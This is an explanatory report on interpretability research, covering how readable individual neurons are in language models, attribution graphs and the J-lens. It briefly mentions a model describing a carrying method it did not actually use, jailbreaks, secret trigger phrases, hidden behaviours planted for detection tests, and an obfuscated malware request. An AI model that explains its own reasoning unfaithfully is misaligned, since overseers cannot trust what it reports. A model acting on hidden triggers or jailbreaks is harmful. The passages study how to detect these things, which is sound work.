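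The 2026 figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the time. The same neuron often responds when "boat" is likely to be the next word. His tool first counted these predictions as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples of strong activations, he finds that about 97% of what he sees is not an arbitrary mixture. He doubts that a single score is very useful, but gave one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

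Cammarata also cites Anthropic's early work on SAEs, in which the median neuron of a one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That network had only 512 neurons, and Cammarata thinks such models were a poor guide to modern ones.

### The gated neuron

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

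Its neurons have two lists of incoming weights instead of one. If x is the vector the neuron reads from the residual stream, the activation is

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z, SiLU returns almost z itself, and for negative z it returns a small negative number, never below about −0.28. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron can be strongly active, and the other factor determines the sign and much of the strength. As in a simpler neuron, the layer then adds a · w_out to the stream. Four invented cases show the possible combinations:

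| w_gate · x | w_up · x | SiLU of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

When the gate is open, the neuron can push the stream strongly along w_out or strongly in the opposite direction. It makes sense to describe these two poles separately, because different inputs produce them and they have opposite effects. In the bottom row, two negative numbers multiply to give a weak positive activation.

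### Removing the weakest activations

A gated neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, which could make it impossible to list the neurons that matter for a given token. To test how many matter, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each token. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%.

If the loss started at 2, it rose to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token fell from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small change for such a large cut, so the weak activations together contribute little to the average prediction on ordinary text. An investigator can therefore ignore most neurons at any one token, though the neurons that matter change from token to token.

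An average can hide serious damage to a few abilities. Part of the paper describes restoring the model's reasoning with the doubly negative activations in the table's bottom row, which suggests that an activation's strength alone is an imperfect guide to its importance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the remaining neurons are interpretable, since a network could compute with a few strong but uninterpretable activations per token.

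The measurement came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Seventeen of them were dense, meaning that they have no router and every token passes through every neuron. For each model, the study found how many of the most active neurons it had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

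| Dense family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed to account for a token fell with model size in all four model families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rose. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days of continuous work to examine the 286,000 neurons needed to account for one token.

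The comparison puts large models at a slight disadvantage because their loss is lower to begin with, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The loss may rise by 0.087 in a model that starts at 3, but by only 0.058 in one that starts at 2. The measure also requires enough neurons to preserve the model's predictions in general, whereas most questions about a model concern one behaviour and need only the neurons involved in it. Even so, the trend is a problem for anyone who hopes that models become easier to follow as they grow.

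inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's percentage depends on what one counts. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If the researcher ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. Both figures are higher than 7.8%, but lower than for the largest Gemma 3 model.

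The router may partly explain why the neurons look clean. If it sent only text about cookery to one expert, a neuron there that responded to "cream" would seem to be about food, even if it would also have responded to face cream. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead, neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron's role is still narrow when the model runs normally, because the router always sorts the tokens, but an account of that role has to include the router. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model, and its router depends less on which token it is handling.

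### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

To find out what strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. Neurons with several important modes had few enough for the researchers to describe each one.

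One neuron, for example, responds mainly to text about Colorado but also, rarely, to text about tornadoes. A search for the texts that activate it most might find only those about Colorado. Grouping the cases by connections could separate out the tornado texts even if a reader would not have thought to.

This method handles chains like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" better than asking only whether a neuron is polysemantic. But someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and a more lenient rule will produce fewer modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron has one meaning depends partly on what counts as one concept, and that some neurons really are polysemantic.

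### Testing the descriptions

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language. A language model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes the test easy because most of it has nothing to do with Colorado. The wrong description, "the Rocky Mountains", would probably score almost as well as the right one. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would make the test harder. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features from randomised networks scored well on a similar test, which is another reason for caution.

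An accuracy of 95% is also less useful than it sounds when the neuron is rarely active. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge will typically flag the one that activates the neuron and about 50 that don't.

The simulation test is more demanding because it tests the description inside the model. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. A judge given only the description then estimated the neuron's activation at each token in the range where the neuron is strongly active, and the researchers substituted those estimates for the real values. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

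The 73% is a share of the loss that "could be restored", which can be less than the total damage from ablation. Suppose ablation raises the loss on some passages from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible simulation of this kind would lower it to 2.02. A result of 73% then means a loss of about 2.04, so the description has undone 58% of the total damage. That is still good evidence that the description captures what the model uses the neuron for. Ablating and simulating one neuron does not show what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

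Agents could also use a neuron's description to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because it goes beyond the data and could easily have failed. It shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but not that it identifies everything that does. For example, if a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, an agent that knew only about Colorado could write text that activates it strongly without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

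### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons, including those in the 2023 project, concern the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead interprets each neuron's output vector, w_out. It uses the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that shows which concepts the model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap, who both work at Anthropic (Shone through its fellowship programme), then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

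One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two apparently unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not include the name. The gate is open only when this neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed.

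This neuron has two meanings when interpreted by its inputs but only one when interpreted by its output. Tigges and colleagues' method could even assign it two modes that produce the same result, if different earlier neurons drive it in each case. Someone who wants to know when the neuron will be active needs to look at its inputs, but an explanation of why the model answered "John" can start from its output.

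Shone and Dunlap report three findings, each in reply to a common objection to studying neurons:

- Neurons seem to mix concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer.
- Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
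- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

The first finding is narrower than the claim that every neuron has one meaning. A neuron could add different concepts in different contexts through its two poles, without ever adding both at once. A lens built to show concepts that the model can verbalise may also miss an output that only switches a later neuron on or off.

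The third finding is both a reply and a concession. If a fact depends on many readable neurons, a person can learn from each of them, but no single neuron will reliably switch the fact on or off. Someone who switched off one related neuron and found the answer unchanged could wrongly conclude that the neuron was unrelated.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a perfectly clear function.

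Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects well-trained networks that are using most of their capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has to carry information from every layer, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. Compression in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors also cites one of Goodfire's own methods, which splits a network's weights into separate working parts and found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If there were far more features than neurons, one might expect more active parts than neurons.

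This would reconcile the newer evidence with the toy models, which showed only that a network can compute with features in superposition. Cammarata's slogan would then apply to only part of the network. A researcher who reads the residual stream directly, which attention works on, would still face overlapping directions.

### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In November 2025 it published work on circuits whose parts are neurons, which later appeared as the paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They compared circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE features and found that the neuron circuits were just as sparse, so a circuit does not need SAE features to stay small.

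The method estimates each neuron's effect from gradients, which is much faster than ablating neurons one at a time. In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The example neuron near the start of this report had an activation of 2.5, and each unit of activation added 0.6 to the score for "n". The estimate is 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, which exactly matches the effect of ablating the neuron because only a weighted sum came after it. For neurons in earlier layers, the functions in later neurons make the relationship nonlinear, so the estimate may be wrong and a researcher has to check it by ablation.

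These results partly address the worry about 286,000 neurons. The largest Gemma model needs that many to predict a token about as well as usual, whereas a circuit contains the neurons that produce one particular behaviour. The results also weaken the practical case for SAEs, because a circuit of neurons consists of the network's own parts. It needs no second network and so has no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues did not claim that every neuron in such a circuit has a single meaning, and their result does not depend on it.

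### The critics and their employers

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports the views of three critics of the October essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of the network that adds by rotation, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly.

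All three responded to the essay before the November papers appeared. The papers partly answer Potts, since others can repeat the simulation test and the count of modes. They don't answer Hilton, whose figure concerns something else. Even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, researchers could still understand only a tiny fraction of what the model does with them.

Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far. He says his findings are not a full solution, and that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

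Several people in the dispute work for organisations with an interest in the outcome. Goodfire sells interpretability. OpenAI considered buying the company in 2026, after its own staff had struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap work, has invested in Goodfire. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse engineering the year before, so he too had taken a public position.

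All of this makes it more important for people without a stake to check the parts that depend on judgement, especially the decision that a neuron has "one main job", though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Goodfire's choice of an open model helps, because anyone can download Qwen and check the results. The group behind the 23-model study plans to test the 90% figure with its own labels, and has invited Goodfire to point out mistakes in its work.

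### Ordinary text and rare inputs

A different criticism applies even if every label is right. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that its importance depends on which texts it used. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has yet seen, but an explanation may add little when the text is familiar. For example, if a neuron for Colorado is active in a passage about Colorado, anyone could have learned the topic by reading the passage.

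The post suggests harder material, including invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random gibberish, and odd tokens known to make models misbehave. It also suggests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and documents that developers give special weight in training, such as the instructions that define a model's character. A neuron might have a use in any of these that it never has in ordinary prose.

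Rare uses of a neuron are easy to miss in a sample. If one strong activation in 1,000 belongs to a second mode, an investigator who examines 100 of them has a 90% chance of seeing none, and would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same calculation applies to Elhage's log line that never fires. The calculation assumes that the sample resembles the inputs that matter, which may not be true of jailbreaks, because they are designed to be unlike ordinary text.

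Measuring loss after removing weak activations has the same weakness. Suppose the neurons that recognise a secret trigger phrase are active on one token in 10 million. Removing them would leave the average loss almost unchanged, although they might be the neurons an investigator most needs to find. The experiments on neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) are more relevant here, because some of them look for behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

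### What "readable" means for a neuron and for a computation

A neuron can be called readable if a person can say when each pole is strongly active and what it then adds to the stream. The description should hold on new text, including near misses such as Utah for Colorado, and values simulated from it should work in place of the neuron's real values. By this standard, the evidence from late 2026 suggests that many neurons in modern language models are readable when they are strongly active on ordinary text. This is a considerable change from the view that the neuron was simply the wrong unit to study. The share of readable neurons is still uncertain, because the 90% figure is preliminary and comes from a company with a stake in the result.

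A computation can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is easy to understand. A single transistor is simple, but when Jonas and Kording studied their chip's transistors one at a time, they learned almost nothing about how the chip carries out instructions. To explain a computation in a language model, a researcher would have to say how the active neurons' contributions combine, including what information attention moves between positions, and why the result is the right answer.

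The labels of two neurons may not predict their combined effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. Hewitt found pairs of vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. A single vector could also steer towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary sums of neuron outputs behave this way. It does show that knowing what two contributions do separately isn't always enough to predict what they do together.

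Success would look like what Nanda and colleagues did with the network that adds by rotation, when they replaced most of its neurons with formulas, all at once, without reducing its accuracy. Tigges and colleagues could try the same with one behaviour in Qwen by using the written descriptions to simulate every neuron in its circuit at the same time. Their result for single neurons doesn't settle whether this would work. If 1,000 simulated neurons each add an error of the same size and the errors are independent, the total error will typically be about 32 times one neuron's error. If the descriptions all miss the same thing, the total could be 1,000 times one neuron's error.

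## Tracing one computation through a large model

An engineer investigating a slow request can trace it through the system. The closest equivalent for a language model is to trace one prompt from its tokens to the next token the model produces.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each internal feature contributed to others. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

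### Building an attribution graph

The researchers chose features as their units because they considered single neurons too mixed. They proceed as follows:

1. They train a readable replacement for the MLPs. It consists of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. An SAE rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.
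2. They add error terms. For the prompt in question, they record the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one, and add it back.
3. They hold attention fixed. The replacement doesn't cover attention, so they copy from the original run how much each position drew on each other position. They treat these numbers, and those in the rescaling steps, as constants.
4. They calculate the links. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. Each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight.
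5. They prune the graph, removing whatever has little influence on the output. Then they label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In a made-up example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has four inputs. A Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0. A feature for capitals with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2. The token "Dallas" contributes 0.5 directly, and an error term, which can't be interpreted, contributes 0.3. The total is 4.0, so the Texas feature accounts for half of it and the error term for 7.5%.

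With the error terms added, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, much as a tangent matches a curve at one point but can be far from it elsewhere. Because the error terms guarantee this match, evidence that the graph is right has to come from the interventions.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other bypassed Texas, as it would if Haiku had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

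Lindsey and colleagues settled on their feature labels and groups before testing them in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed stronger activation, and in those the replacement for Texas was not a US state.

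The swap is better evidence than an ablation because the graph predicted a particular new answer, which a merely damaged model would be unlikely to give. However, the California features came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, so they may have encoded part of that answer. Researchers later tested for this problem using a different method, the J-lens.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows several paths running in parallel, unlike the method children learn of adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens. One path estimates the sum as roughly 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

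The features for "6 plus 9" act like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature's input is the sum of a part p(x) that depends on the first number and a part q(y) that depends on the second. Suppose one feature were active for every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) would both be positive. But

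[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too, and the feature would wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can recognise a sum in one step, so something has to recognise particular pairs first.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digits, the path for the answer's size stayed mostly intact, and suppressing the features for size did not affect the path for the last digit. This is evidence against the model using the school method, in which the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones.

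The answers themselves are less conclusive. Suppressing the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

A better test of the label came from outside arithmetic. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

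Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It described the school method, including carrying the 1, although the graph for its answer contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, by judgement rather than measurement, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

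Ameisen and colleagues give more exact figures for a small 18-layer model. Without error terms, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was very confident. With error terms, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important parts of a representative graph. But they could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, because gaps accumulate. If a fifth is missing at every step, 64% remains after two steps and 51% after three.

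Because the method fixes attention, its graphs also don't explain why the model attends to a particular word. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally". Attention presumably went to that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph doesn't show this. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step backwards in this respect. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option marked as correct, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

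Error terms can also make a computation impossible to trace. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. The researchers could not find the source of the refusal because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual inputs matter most.

The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes the inactive ones explain the answer. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

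Finally, the replacement may reach the right values by different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. Cross-layer features may contribute to this mismatch. For a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid any such reinforcement in the original. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post in which Georg Lange and others argue that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits.

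### Later improvements

Attention depends on information at two positions, so a researcher can in principle divide an attention score among pairs of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, a follow-up to the original work, addresses this problem. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites the follow-up.

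Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, they reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense but again had missing pieces and some parts nobody could interpret. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow work of labelling and grouping features. Its authors call their grouping method naive because it ignores where features are in the model and how influence flows between them. They tested it on one model and a limited set of tasks. It also works on graphs made of neurons.

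### Reading unspoken steps with the J-lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a less resource-intensive way to look for intermediate steps. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later.

The lens is based on small nudges. If someone slightly changes the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, the final stream changes at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the relationship is linear, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

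J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for each token. They take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ, which amounts to assuming that every layer represents concepts the same way the final layer does.

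Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the final layer scores "eight" by the first and "spider" by the second. Halfway through the model, the activation is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "eight" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. If the rows of J_ℓ are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), then J_ℓh is (1.1, 2.8), and "spider" comes out on top. (This leaves out the rescaling.)

Averaging over many texts separates the model's general readiness to mention a concept from its use of that concept in a particular prompt, so the lens can pick up words that the model is not about to say. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, following the order of the calculation.

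Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these word directions, typically no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for deliberate thought and speech in people.

### Testing the J-lens

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts in its activations. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", and the two directions are perpendicular, the swap changes it to 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" without changing the rest. After the swap, the model answered 6 legs instead of 8. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps made the predicted new answer the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5,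 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might have contained some of the answer "6", and the Texas swap has the same possible problem. If it did, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, typically by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence that the model computes the intermediate concept first and then uses it.

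The researchers also found directions for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

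In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A concept's appearance in the lens is therefore not enough to show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

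### What others made of it

Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which found the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. Nanda's group reproduced the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to calculate the lens. He expects the lens to miss some important concepts and produce many false positives, which makes it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. On some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the evidence about the order of the steps may be weaker for that model.

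Nanda also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm. The J-lens mainly finds variables. It can show 21 and then 42, but not how the model doubled 21.

The lens is also limited to concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering the model away from them seemed to make it worse at working out the context. These preliminary results suggest that models have concepts that no single token in an English vocabulary expresses.

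*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its author, a self-described beginner, checked the code carefully and tried several variations. The experiment measured how well each lens predicted the tokens that came next, not whether it revealed unspoken steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in every model, but it provides little evidence about the multi-step questions in the Claude experiments.

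In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close parallels with the human workspace, discuss their limits and propose further tests. *J-Space* (2026), an outside explainer, is sceptical of headlines that turned the research into a story about mind reading and consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The experiments on spiders and sums don't depend on the comparison with the brain.

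### Comparison with a software trace

The J-lens is like printing the values of some variables while a program runs, and an attribution graph is closer to the trace that a system such as Google's Dapper records of a web request.

| | Trace of a web request | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Services that programmers built and named | Features that a second network learned and someone labelled afterwards |
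| Links | Calls that the system recorded as they happened | Effects that researchers calculated in a partial replacement |
| Gaps | Work inside a service, and the reasons for a delay | Error terms, the reasons for attention, and inactive features |
| Scope | A whole request | One output token |
| Confirmation | Stopping the suspected cause | Changing features in the original model |

The first two differences matter most. An engineer may misunderstand why the storage service was slow but can be confident that it exists and that the search service called it. In an attribution graph, both "Texas" and its link to Austin are hypotheses.

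Error terms make part of the gap visible, but the missing explanation of attention is easier to overlook because the usual scores count contributions carried by attention as explained. The graph for the Aunt Sally prompt could therefore score well on completeness while omitting the key step.

Researchers can rerun exactly the same prompt through a network with one internal value changed, an advantage over engineers, who can rarely repeat a live system's traffic so precisely. This repeatability makes it practical to test the important links in a graph. An untested link deserves much less trust than a recorded call.

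### Answers longer than one token

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but people usually want to know why a model gave a whole answer. Default pruning left 55 nodes in the graph for one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts. At that size, the graphs for a 300-token answer would have 16,500 nodes in total. Many would repeat, but someone would still have to work out which of the 300 choices mattered.

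Each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which a single token at a critical point changed the later reasoning and the final answer, and causal evidence that some written tokens store intermediate results and pass them on. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the strongest J-space contents while a model solved school mathematics problems did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think writing lets the model keep in the text what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, a complete account has to trace the computation through the written text as well as the network.

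Researchers can use a few methods to study computation beyond a single token. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and they influenced earlier words in that line as well as the last. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word at this point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, though the replacement model may have lacked the features needed to detect it in the others.

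*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which attributes a span of output to the input and follows influence through the intermediate tokens for a limited number of steps. FlashTrace identifies which tokens mattered, but not what the network computed from them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes SAEs trained on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. An average can summarise what a turn was about, but it loses the order of events, which is needed to explain a long chain of reasoning.

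### What counts as a circuit

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a circuit as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every connection in a network, marking it as in or out of the circuit. A network with 1,000 connections therefore has 2^1,000 circuits, so the definition alone does little to identify which one explains a behaviour. That depends mainly on the further conditions a researcher adds, such as how small the circuit must be and how well it must reproduce the behaviour.

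Researchers also disagree about which inputs a circuit should cover. An attribution graph covers one prompt, while older studies usually looked for one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that examples of the same task can rely on different mechanisms, which a search over the whole task may merge into one circuit. It recommends grouping examples by the computation they share, but someone then has to work out what each group has in common.

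"The circuit for addition" could mean the graph for 36 + 59, the path that gives the last digit of any sum, or all 2,931 features that Ameisen and colleagues found prominent on two-digit sums in their small model. Each definition is reasonable, but a claim about one may not hold for the others.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which one popular method produced markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that studies also define their units of analysis differently, so two circuits for the same behaviour may not consist of comparable parts.

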